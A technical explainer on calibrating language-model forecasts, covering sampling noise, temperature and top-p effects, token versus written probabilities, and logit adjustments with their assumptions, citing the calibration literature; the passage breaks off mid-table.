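For a model whose answer probability is 31%, the formula gives the following.

| Number of replies | Standard error | Range of two standard errors either way |
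|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6 points | 2% to 60% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 22% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 28% to 34% |

Halving the error takes four times as many replies. Claude's compatibility interface returns one reply per request, so a single forecast based on a thousand replies takes a thousand requests. Ten replies take only ten requests, but they show little more than whether the model strongly favors one answer.

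Post-trained models often give the same answer every time. Ten replies of "No" lead to an estimate of 0% with a standard error of zero, which is far too confident. A model with an answer probability of 20% would produce ten straight "No" replies about 11% of the time. The usual repair is smoothing, which adds one imaginary reply of each kind:

smoothed estimate = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Adding one reply of each kind to the count turns 0 out of 10 into 8.3% and 0 out of 100 into 1.0%. Adding half a reply of each kind instead turns 0 out of 10 into 4.5%. The result depends heavily on the rule and the number of replies, so a forecaster who plans to fit a correction should keep both fixed.

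Sampling settings can also distort the estimate. Many interfaces have a "top-p" setting, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a given share. At a top-p of 0.7, a model that gives "No" 75% and "Yes" 25% never answers "Yes", so sampling estimates the probability of "Yes" as 0%. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) sampled Claude at 0.7, the default at the time, so its sampled figures for Claude probably overstate the model's confidence. Claude 4.7 and later models accept only a top-p of 0.99, which cuts off very little. They also reject temperatures below 1, which would distort the frequencies too.

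### Reading after the model has reasoned

Anthropic switches reasoning on by default in its Claude 5 models, so repeated sampling there counts conclusions, each reached after a fresh piece of reasoning. With an open-weight model, one could also let it reason and then read the answer token. Either way, the answer probability is now an average over everything the model might have written first:

P("Yes") = sum over reasonings of P(reasoning) × P("Yes", given that reasoning)

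Suppose a model's reasoning favours "Yes" in 40% of runs, after which the model gives "Yes" a probability of 98%, and favours "No" in the other 60%, after which it gives "Yes" a probability of 2%. A single run will show either 98% or 2%, because the answer token mostly restates the conclusion the reasoning has already reached. The average is 40.4%, but estimating it takes many runs. Reading the token's probability in each run requires almost as many runs as counting "Yes" and "No" answers, since nearly all the variation is between runs.

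Even a precise average over runs may be a poor forecast. A model that puts the chance of a filing at 30% in every run can still answer "No" every time, because "No" is the more likely answer, and the average will then be near 0%. The useful number is the 30% in the reasoning, so it is simpler to ask a model that reasons for a written probability.

Text that the model writes before stating a probability can also distort that number. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same news item as positive or negative many times and then state its confidence. On average, the stated confidence was 0.034 higher when the model had sampled the label for "positive". Asking for the one-word answer and the written probability in separate requests avoids this problem.

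### Token probabilities against written ones

People who tried to get forecasts from GPT-3 already used both kinds of probability. In early 2023, both produced mediocre forecasts, and people have continued to argue about which is better.

Tian and colleagues made the best-known case for having a model write out its probabilities. They tested five post-trained models on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions, and measured how far confidence was from accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, the average calibration error was 0.140 for the model's own answer probabilities and 0.068 for written ones. For GPT-4 on science questions, the difference was small (0.219 against 0.201), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the error of the written probabilities to 0.056.

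However, they didn't read any token probabilities, but drew ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one. They report that drawing 20 answers from GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve calibration, so sampling noise is not the whole explanation. Written probabilities also did worse than sampling when the measure rewarded resolution. After fitting a temperature to each kind of confidence, GPT-4's Brier score on trivia (lower is better) was 0.077 with sampling and 0.084 with a written probability, while Claude 1's scores were 0.117 and 0.160.

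*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares all three readings where possible. The table shows each reading's calibration error, averaged over four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Written | Share of ten samples | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.127 | 0.124 | Not available |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.066 | 0.108 | Not available |
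| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 0.204 | 0.157 | 0.110 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.192 |

Written probabilities worked best for the strongest model, but token probabilities worked much better for the two open ones. Sampling was also a poor substitute for token probabilities. Part of the reason may be that the most common of ten sampled answers tends to be overrepresented by chance. If two answers are equally likely, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average. A forecaster who always measures the share of "Yes" answers avoids this bias.

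In such comparisons, the prompt usually changes the answers as well as the confidence. On one set of questions, Baichuan2 was right 58% of the time when it had to write a probability and 67% when it didn't. Kim and Kang (2026) removed this problem in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and a written probability on four sets of questions. They then kept both fixed and changed only the text before the guess when they read the guess's token probability.

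The choice of prompt determined whether token scores or written probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The guess's average token score (the geometric mean over its tokens) was 0.149 when it followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. A right answer had a higher token score than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time in the original prompt. Written probabilities ranked the right answer higher 70% of the time.

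The average calibration error was 0.31 in both cases, which hid almost all of the change. The scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in the original prompt. A correction fitted to one reading did not work for the other. Most of the change in ranking came from adding an instruction to give a short guess, before the prompt mentioned confidence.

The effect is probably smaller for forecasters who use one-word answers. When Kim and Kang had the models choose a lettered option, the better method for ranking never changed, but the calibration comparison still changed a good deal for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. They didn't test forecasting questions or models that reason before answering.

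There is less evidence on forecasts. Yuan and colleagues took ten outputs from LLaMA-7B for each of 226 yes-or-no questions and combined them in five ways. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, but the score for confidence ranged from 0.29, when they averaged the raw confidence of the outputs that agreed with the majority, to 0.62, when they took a geometric mean. Written probabilities mostly failed in early trials because the old, small models produced too few usable numbers.

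The paper calls its score a Brier score, but the formula measures the squared distance from a figure based on the Metaculus crowd's last forecast. That figure is only 0.73 even when the crowd was certain of the right outcome. The worst possible score is therefore 0.53 on any question where the crowd favoured the right outcome, which makes an average of 0.62 hard to explain. The experiment is a reason to choose the method of combining outputs in advance, but it is not a good guide to which method to choose.

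Chen and colleagues provide a better test, with real outcomes. They asked GPT-4o whether overnight news would help or hurt a company's shares, then simulated buying the shares it said would be helped and betting against those it said would be hurt the next day. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, of 4.24. Trading only when the token probabilities indicated the most confidence raised it to 5.15, while trading only on the rest gave −0.39. Selecting trades by the model's written confidence lowered the ratio. The token probabilities clearly held information that the written ones lacked, at least for this older model. Chen and colleagues used them only to rank the news, because they expected the probabilities to be too concentrated to take literally.

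## The logit adjustment and its assumptions

Unlike Chen and colleagues' ranking of the news, a forecast depends on the exact size of the probability. The logit adjustment changes the size of the forecasts while keeping their order, by stretching and shifting the log-odds:

new log-odds = slope × old log-odds + intercept

Raising e to the power of each side gives the same rule for odds:

new odds = e^intercept × (old odds)^slope

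For example, a forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. A slope of 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1. An intercept of −0.69 then multiplies them by e^(−0.69), or one half. The result is 1.5 to 1, a forecast of 60%.

### Temperature as a slope

Temperature scaling divides every token logit by a number T before applying the softmax function. If y and n are the token logits of "Yes" and "No", and no other token counts, the probability of "Yes" becomes

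P("Yes") = e^(y/T) / (e^(y/T) + e^(n/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y − n)/T))

The log-odds are now (y − n)/T, which is the original log-odds times 1/T. Temperature scaling is therefore a logit adjustment with slope 1/T and intercept zero.

Suppose the logits are 3.1 for "Yes" and 2.0 for "No". At a temperature of 1, the difference of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.750 for "Yes". A higher temperature moves this probability toward 0.5, and a lower one moves it toward 1.

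| Temperature | Slope | Log-odds | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.20 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.568 |

A forecaster who has only logprobs can use them in place of the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the two give the same result at every temperature. Every token's logprob differs from its logit by the same amount, so the difference between the values for "Yes" and "No" is the same either way.

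When each answer has several spellings, the result depends on whether the forecaster adds up the spellings' probabilities before or after scaling the logits. In the earlier example with four spellings of "Yes" and four of "No", adding first gave an answer probability of 31.0%, which becomes 40.1% after applying a slope of 0.5 to its logit. Dividing every token logit by 2 before adding gives 37.6%. Either order can work, as long as the forecaster uses the same one for fitting and forecasting.

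The fitted slope also indicates how the probabilities are miscalibrated. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. A slope near 1 was consistent with calibration. A slope above 1 meant that the probabilities, in Cox's words, "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". A slope between 0 and 1 meant that they varied too much.

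### What a slope alone can do

Mattei and Loureiro prove that, in temperature scaling, raising the temperature always spreads a model's probabilities more evenly over the answers to a given question. For a yes-or-no question, this moves the forecast towards 50%.

They warn that the average over many inputs can behave differently from the individual forecasts. For example, forecasts of 99%, 30% and 30% average 53.0%. A slope of 0.5 turns them into 90.9%, 39.6% and 39.6%. Each forecast moves towards 50%, but their average moves further from it, to 56.7%. If about half of such events happen, the correction has made the forecasts too high on average.

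Another theorem shows that, among all distributions with a chosen entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread), temperature scaling gives the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof requires a single most likely answer and some probability on every answer. This is a good argument for temperature scaling on a question with many possible answers, such as who will win an election. On a yes-or-no question the result is nearly trivial, because only two forecasts have any given entropy. For instance, 63.4% and 36.6% have the same entropy, and temperature scaling gives the one on the same side of 50% as the original.

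Their main new result is that, among corrections that compute the new logits as weighted sums of the old ones plus constants, only temperature scaling never changes the most likely answer. With two possible answers, for example, adding an intercept can change which one is more likely. A slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5 move any forecast between 50% and 62% below 50%.

Mattei and Loureiro's conclusion that temperature scaling is the better choice for very accurate classifiers doesn't apply to forecasting. If events that a model puts at 60% happen 40% of the time, the correction should move those forecasts below 50%. An intercept also doesn't change the ranking of the questions.

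A slope alone has a disadvantage of its own, which is that it leaves 50% fixed and moves everything else towards or away from it. Suppose a fifth of the events in a set of questions happen, and a model's forecasts are too extreme. A slope of 0.5 turns a forecast of 10% into 25%, which is above the base rate, although the model considered the event less likely than usual. Shrinking towards the base rate would make more sense. To leave a chosen forecast fixed, the forecaster sets

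intercept = (1 − slope) × log-odds of the fixed forecast

The log-odds of 20% are −1.39, so with a slope of 0.5, an intercept of −0.69 leaves a forecast of 20% unchanged. The forecast of 10% then becomes 14.3%.

### The intercept as a change of base rate

The intercept has a second interpretation, which comes from Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of the event, given the evidence = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

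The likelihood ratio is how much more often this evidence appears before events that happen than before events that don't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the event = log-odds of the base rate + ln(likelihood ratio)

If the base rate changes and the likelihood ratio stays the same, only the first term changes. The correction is therefore an intercept:

intercept = log-odds of the new base rate − log-odds of the old base rate

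Suppose a model's forecasts are calibrated on questions where half the events happen, and it assigns 0.75 to a question from a set where only a fifth do. The log-odds of 0.75 are 1.10. The intercept is the log-odds of the new base rate minus the log-odds of the old one, or −1.39 − 0 = −1.39. Adding the intercept to 1.10 gives −0.29, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the model assigns 0.75 to 30% of the events that happen and 10% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 events happen, it assigns 0.75 to 150 that happen and 50 that don't, so 75% of these forecasts come true. If only 200 of the 1,000 happen, it assigns 0.75 to 60 that happen and 80 that don't, so 60 out of 140, or 43%, come true.

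Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive the general formula for any number of answers in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their motivating example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on such data gives probabilities for a population in which half the people are sick, so a doctor has to correct them before using them on ordinary patients.

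Forecasters rarely know in advance what share of a new batch of events will happen. Saerens and colleagues estimate this share from the model's outputs. Their method corrects the forecasts using a guess at the new base rate, takes the average of the corrected forecasts as the next guess, and repeats. Suppose a model gives only two forecasts, 75% and 25%, and both are calibrated on questions where half the events happen. In a new batch, 35% of its forecasts are 75%, so the average forecast is 42.5%. Correcting the forecasts with 42.5% as the base rate lowers the average to 37.0%, and further rounds bring it to 20%. This estimate is correct if the model still gives 75% to three quarters of the events that happen and a quarter of those that don't.

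A test of the method used artificial data and a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. Correcting the outputs with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. The method needs outputs that are already fairly well calibrated, so it is riskier with raw token probabilities.

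### Other corrections that are intercepts

Several fields use this correction under different names. Political scientists know it from *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001), which calls it prior correction. One of the paper's datasets covers pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of its 303,814 observations are of pairs at war. Collecting good data on every peaceful pair is expensive, so King and Zeng recommend taking all the wars and a random sample of the rest, fitting a logistic regression, and then correcting only its constant term.

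If the sample has equal numbers of wars and non-wars, the correction is the log-odds of 0.34% minus the log-odds of 50%, which is −5.67. If the uncorrected regression gave a pair of countries a 75% chance of war, the corrected one would give them 1.0%.

Machine-learning researchers use an intercept for the opposite purpose. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, wanted image classifiers to recognize rare classes. A classifier can get a low error rate by ignoring such classes, so they aimed instead to lower the average of the error rates on each class. Their method subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. (They call this "logit adjustment", but its basic form has no slope to fit.)

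With two answers, where "Yes" is right 20% of the time, the subtraction adds 1.39 to the log-odds of "Yes". This reverses the base-rate correction, changing the assumed share of events that happen from a fifth to a half, and turns 0.43 back into 0.75. The adjusted probability is useful for deciding which cases to flag, but it is a poor forecast because an event with a 30% chance would come out at 63%.

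In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimate an intercept without using any outcomes. They gave GPT-3 a few movie reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by "N/A" in place of a new review. The two labels should have been equally likely, but the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gives that answer when the input is "N/A".

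After rescaling, this amounts to subtracting the answer's log-odds under an empty prompt. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.65 when the question is blank and 0.75 on a real question. The log-odds are 0.62 and 1.10, and subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 0.618. Holtzman and colleagues divide by the answer's probability after a short stub, which works the same way.

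The published formula passes the divided probabilities through a softmax function instead of rescaling them to sum to 1. This doesn't change the top answer, which was all Zhao and colleagues wanted, but it would badly distort forecasts. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.65 on the empty prompt, softmax would turn a 99% forecast for "Yes" into 82%, and no "Yes" forecast could go much higher. Rescaling would turn the same 99% into 98.2%.

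The rest of this section covers the assumptions behind these corrections. The first few apply to any logit adjustment, while the last ones matter only when the intercept comes from base rates or an empty prompt.

### The raw order is right

The adjustment keeps the forecasts in order, so it assumes that events with higher raw probabilities happen more often. This has to hold for the frequency of events at each forecast level, but not for every pair of events.

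The assumption usually holds, at least roughly. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) fitted a more flexible correction to conventional classifiers on 41 datasets. Their fitting method could have produced a curve that went down as the score went up, but it never did. Plaut and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions also support the assumption for language models, at least the more accurate ones.

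The logit adjustment fails when something irrelevant determines the raw probability, as word order did for GPT-4o mini in the marble experiments. Ranking those problems by the model's probability for "purple" would not rank them by the chance of drawing a purple marble, and no slope or intercept could correct the ranking.

### The true relation is a straight line in log-odds

Even when the order is right, the correct adjustment might be a curve. Kull and colleagues show when a straight line is exactly right. Suppose that a model's scores follow a normal distribution among events that happen and another among events that don't, with different means but the same variance. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score x is then

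ln(likelihood ratio) = −(x − m₁)²/(2v) + (x − m₀)²/(2v)

where m₁ is the mean score for events, m₀ the mean for non-events and v the variance. The x² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line. If the scores are the model's log-odds, Bayes' rule gives

slope = (m₁ − m₀)/v

intercept = log-odds of the base rate − slope × (m₁ + m₀)/2

For example, let the mean log-odds be 1.5 for events and −0.5 for non-events, with a variance of 4 in each group and a base rate of 50%. The slope is 2/4 = 0.5 and the intercept is −0.25, so the adjustment changes a raw forecast of 90% to 70%. The slope would be 1 only if the gap between the means equalled the variance. When the variance is larger than the gap, as it is here, the model is overconfident.

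Normal distributions lead to a straight line, but so do many others, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which Platt scaling, fitted on enough data, is calibrated for classifiers with very many inputs.

The straight line fails if the variances differ, because the x² terms no longer cancel. Berta and colleagues show that the right correction then includes the square of the log-odds, and adding that term improved on the straight line in their experiments. The effect can be large. In an invented example where half the events happen, the model's log-odds have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for events that happen, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 for those that don't.

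| Model's log-odds | Model's forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 21.1% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 97.5% |

This could describe a model that usually recognizes non-events but sometimes misses an event completely. A few events that happen get very low forecasts, and very few non-events do. Forecasts of 4.7% therefore come true more often than forecasts of 26.9%, so the order is wrong at the low end too. A straight line fitted to all the data would fit reasonably well in the upper half of the table but badly at the bottom, where a forecaster may feel safest.

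Platt scaling can also fail when the forecaster applies the straight line to the wrong scale. Kull and colleagues found datasets on which Platt scaling, also called logistic calibration, made a classifier's probabilities worse when they applied it to the probabilities instead of the log-odds. On the log-odds scale, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every forecast unchanged. No slope and intercept do this on the probability scale, so the correction damages forecasts that were already calibrated. Software for Platt scaling may accept any kind of score, so the forecaster has to convert probabilities to log-odds first.

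### One slope suits every question

Kull and colleagues give a simple case in which a slope fully corrects overconfidence. Naive Bayes, a classification method, treats each piece of evidence as independent. If it receives k copies of the same evidence, it counts every copy, which multiplies the log-odds by k. A slope of 1/k restores the right probability.

Something similar could happen to a language model that reads the news. Suppose five articles repeat one agency report, which would justify raising a forecast from 50% to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A model that treated the articles as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and reach 88.4%. A slope of 0.2 brings this back to 60%.

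The right slope depends on the number of copies. If another question has only one article, the model's forecast of 60% is already correct, so the right slope is 1. A compromise slope of 0.5 would turn the 88.4% into 73.4% and the 60% into 55.1%, when both should be 60%. This might still lower the average error, even though it makes the second forecast worse.

A single slope is more plausible when the distortion depends only on the model's probability, not on the question. The earlier calculation of how post-training could exaggerate log-odds meets this condition, because the exaggeration depended only on the true chance and a constant. If the distortion varies between questions, a forecaster can fit separate slopes to groups of them, for example by how far away the deadline is. Mattei and Loureiro also cite work in which a neural network chooses a temperature for each input. Both approaches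 need more resolved questions than a single slope does.

### Only the base rate changes

The base-rate correction assumes that the model's outputs for events that happen have the same distribution in the old and new settings, and that its outputs for non-events do too. Only the proportions of events and non-events may differ. The assumption holds by design if a researcher removes "No" questions at random to get a balanced set.

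King and Zeng describe how easily the assumption fails. Suppose a researcher compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the others in having sought medical care and received the right tests. A model fitted to this sample might partly learn to recognize people who go to the doctor, and correcting the intercept would not fix this.

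A set of forecasting questions can have the same flaw if its author takes the events from newspaper headlines and the non-events from an archive of old questions. Using only questions that have already resolved can also cause it. A question about whether something will happen before December 31 can resolve "Yes" in March, but it can usually resolve "No" only at the end of the year, so the questions that resolve by June include too many events. An intercept would correct the proportions, but events that happen early may also have had clearer warning signs than those that happen in the autumn. If so, the model would look better at spotting events than it is.

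*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) reports another example in image classifiers. Retraining all of a model's parameters makes its representations of the training images in each class more alike, while its representations of new images from rare classes stay widely spread. Because rare classes are then represented differently in training and in use, adjusting for their frequency isn't enough.

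The raw probabilities must also have been right for the old base rate. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the "calibration assumption", and Menon and colleagues note that neural networks often violate it, so one may need to calibrate the probabilities first. Suppose the raw 0.75 is overconfident and its logit should be multiplied by a slope of 0.5. The table of temperatures gives 0.634 for that slope, and moving from a base rate of one half to one fifth lowers it to 0.30. Without the slope, the forecast would be 0.43. Applying the slope after the base-rate change would give 0.46, because it would also halve that change.

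### An empty prompt reveals the bias on real questions

Zhao and colleagues' correction assumes that the model's bias towards an answer is as strong on real inputs as on a blank one. They found fairly good evidence for this on simple classification tasks. GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When the prompt contained three "Positive" examples followed by one "Negative", it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

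The combined effect was usually a simple shift. For one prompt, the model would have been right 94% of the time if a review counted as positive only when the probability of "Positive" was above 68%. That threshold is equivalent to an intercept of −0.75. Averaging the model's answers to three kinds of empty input and correcting for that average raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Each prompt needs its own correction because the bias depends on the examples in the prompt and their order.

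The assumption fails when the blank input has a meaning of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both with "N/A" made the model more likely to say that the sentence answered the question, probably because the two texts were identical. Subtracting that shift added a bias to the model's predictions on real questions instead of removing one.

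A further problem in forecasting is that 50% is not obviously the right answer to a blank question. Zhao and colleagues could expect an even split because their example gave no reason to prefer either of its two labels. But if only 40% of the events in a set of questions happen, a model with no information about a particular event should give it a probability of 40%. A lean towards "No" on an empty prompt could then be useful information about how such questions tend to resolve, and removing it would make the forecasts too high.

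A better intercept for such a set would move the empty-prompt answer to the base rate:

intercept = log-odds of the base rate − log-odds of the empty-prompt answer

With a base rate of 40% and an empty-prompt "Yes" probability of 0.65, the intercept is −0.41 − 0.62 = −1.02, and the raw probability of 0.750 becomes 0.519 instead of 0.618. But the base rate normally has to come from resolved questions. A forecaster who has the model's answers to those questions can fit the intercept directly to the outcomes, without assuming anything about empty prompts.

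## Temperature when generating and temperature when correcting

A slope fitted to outcomes corrects a model's probabilities regardless of what distorted them. One common source of distortion is the temperature people choose when generating text, which acts as a slope on the log-odds. A forecaster who doesn't know that a temperature was applied may mistake its effect for overconfidence in the model, and the correction will fail as soon as somebody changes the temperature.

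### Three temperatures

The sampling temperature is set in the request. The model divides its token logits by this number before picking each token, so a low value makes the replies more alike. A forecaster fits the calibration temperature to known outcomes and applies it to existing probabilities, so it doesn't affect what the model writes. A third temperature applies to the logprobs that an interface reports. It is 1 if the software computes them before applying the sampling temperature, and otherwise it equals the sampling temperature.

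If the token logit of "Yes" is 1.0 higher than that of "No" and all other tokens are ignored, the probability of "Yes" is 73.1%. A sampling temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so the model writes "Yes" 88.1% of the time. The interface might report either figure. A calibration temperature of 2, fitted to past outcomes, would turn 73.1% into 62.2%. Applying it to 88.1% by mistake gives 73.1%, which cancels the sampling temperature but leaves the model's overconfidence uncorrected.

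"Calibration" can also mean fitting a sampling temperature. In *Test-Time Calibration for Parallel Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025) fit a temperature to each mathematical problem, using the attempts that a separate scoring model rated highest, and then generate further attempts at that temperature. They point out that this differs from calibrating confidence. The fitted temperature doesn't measure how often the model is right.

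The share of "Yes" in repeated replies always reflects the sampling temperature. Whether logprobs reflect it depends on the software, and sometimes on its version. According to the *v1 user guide* for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the V1 engine differs from the older V0 engine in computing logprobs from the model's raw output, before temperature or penalties are applied. A fuller copy of the guide, *Differences from V0*, describes a "logprobs-mode" setting that switches to "processed" values, which include the temperature and any removal of unlikely tokens. Two people can therefore run the same model at the same sampling temperature and record different probabilities.

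If the documentation doesn't specify whether the reported logprobs include the temperature, you can find out by asking the same one-word question at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and subtracting the logprob of "No" from that of "Yes" each time. In the earlier list of ten tokens, the logprobs were −1.43 for "Yes" and −0.78 for "No", a difference of −0.65. At the lower temperature, the difference will still be −0.65 if the interface reports raw values, or −1.30 if the temperature is already included.

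With an open-weight model, one can also compute the logprobs directly. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user on vLLM's forum divided the model's logits by the temperature and compared the resulting logprobs with vLLM's. The user reported a remaining relative error of under 1% and attributed it to numerical precision. Confusing a temperature of 1 with 0.5 would cause a far larger error, because halving the temperature doubles the log-odds.

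### Undoing the sampling temperature

For a one-token answer, the sampling temperature is easy to undo. Let y and n be the token logits of "Yes" and "No", T the sampling temperature and s the share of "Yes" among the replies. With enough replies,

log-odds of s = (y − n)/T

Multiplying both sides by T gives the log-odds at a temperature of 1:

y − n = T × log-odds of s

Suppose a model answers "Yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The log-odds of 88% are 1.99. Multiplying by the temperature gives 1.00, which corresponds to a raw answer probability of 73%. This probability may still need a correction based on outcomes.

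A forecaster who always samples at the same temperature doesn't need to undo it, because the fitted slope will account for it. If the right slope is 0.5 for the raw log-odds, it is 0.25 for the log-odds of shares sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and both give the same forecasts. Undoing the temperature is necessary when it changes between fitting and forecasting, or when someone wants to compare shares with raw logprobs.

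The formula assumes that each answer is a single token. In the earlier list, "Yes" and "No" had four spellings each, and adding up their probabilities gave an answer probability of 31.0%. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the model would favour the most common spellings more strongly, and "Yes" in any spelling would make up 20.7% of the yes-or-no replies. The formula converts this to 33.8%, not the original 31.0%. Counting each spelling separately and raising each share to the power T before adding and rescaling corrects the error. This works because applying a temperature to a set of probabilities is the same as raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling, as Mattei and Loureiro show.

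The formula also works only if the software hasn't removed unlikely tokens, and a low temperature makes removal more likely. Suppose a model gives "No" 75% and "Yes" 25%, and the top-p filter is set to 0.85. At a temperature of 1, the filter keeps both answers. At 0.5, "No" rises to 90%, which is enough to reach the threshold without "Yes". If the software applies the temperature before the filter, the model never answers "Yes", and no formula can recover the original 25% from its answers.

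Even without such a filter, a low temperature can hide the less likely answer. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 95%, it writes "Yes" 99.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, so there is about a three in four chance that a hundred replies will all be "Yes". At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the likelier answer, so the replies show only which answer is likelier.

### Why undoing fails after reasoning

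The formula no longer works if the model reasons before it answers. Suppose half of the model's reasoning paths end with log-odds of +2 for "Yes" and half with −1, and the sampling temperature affects only the final token.

| Reasoning path | "Yes" at temperature 1 | "Yes" at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at log-odds of +2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Ends at log-odds of −1 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Average of the two | 57.5% | 55.1% |

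A forecaster who sees 55.1% and applies the formula gets 52.5%. The right answer is 57.5%, so the formula doubles the error. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds on each path, but it does not double the log-odds of the average. In this example, halving the temperature moves the average towards 50%, and the formula then moves it even closer to 50%.

In practice, the sampling temperature applies to every token of the reasoning, so it also changes how often the model takes each path. Suppose the first word decides the path, and at a temperature of 1 the model takes the +2 path 40% of the time and the −1 path 60% of the time. The overall share of "Yes" is then 51.4%. At 0.5, the model takes the +2 path only 31% of the time, and the share falls to 38.5%. The formula corrects this to 44.2%, which is still below 50%, while the true share at a temperature of 1 is above it. With a single-token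 answer, changing the temperature could not have moved the share across 50%.

Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which lowering the temperature makes the texts more varied over part of the temperature range. The two options for the first token have probabilities of 51% and 49%. After the more likely one, the options for the second token are also split 51% to 49%, but after the other, one option has a probability of 99%. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the first, less predictable branch more often. Applying a temperature to whole texts would avoid this, but it would require a sum over every possible text.

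Experiments with reasoning models confirm that temperature affects which problems a model solves. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, the best temperature for Qwen3-4B differed from question to question. Spreading the attempts over several temperatures, instead of using the default of 0.6 for all of them, raised the share of problems solved by 7.3 percentage points on average across the models and five benchmarks. If you sample such a model's answers at a temperature of 0.6, you can't convert the share of "Yes" into the share you would get at 1.

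One response is to sample at a temperature of 1 from the start, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for their 50 answers per question. This can reduce accuracy. Tang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, found that high values significantly lowered the accuracy of small models on mathematical problems, and settled on 0.8. Where the interface allows a choice, it makes sense to pick a temperature at which the model reasons well, keep it fixed, and fit the correction to the answer shares produced at that temperature.

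Raising the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for a correction. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested models on producing random samples that follow a requested distribution. Most models gave far fewer valid outputs above a temperature of 1.5. For ten of the twelve models, fine-tuning matched the distribution better than even the best temperature for each prompt, chosen in hindsight.

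### From one temperature to many

The hope that a single temperature could correct a post-trained language model's calibration goes back to a short experiment at Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied pretrained models, whose probabilities for lettered answer options were already well calibrated. It also tested a model that had been further trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. That model's calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three sets of questions. This temperature is equivalent to a slope of 0.4, which turns 95% into 76.5%.

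The most encouraging part of the result is that the same temperature worked on all three sets, which suggests that training had exaggerated the log-odds in much the same way on each. This also fits the earlier calculation, in which training for reward roughly multiplied the log-odds by a constant. But Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning, which developers have since adopted, might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

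Two projects in 2024 replaced the single temperature with one that varies. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for every token. They add one layer to the model to compute this temperature from the model's internal state. They train the layer on an ordinary set of instructions and responses that includes no test questions. The training raises the probability of the model's top token when it matches the response, and otherwise pulls the probabilities towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

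The table shows Brier scores for Llama-2-7b-Chat's confidence in its own answers. The last column, added for comparison, is the score for always using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence.

| Questions | Accuracy | Uncorrected | One temperature | Adaptive temperature | Always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
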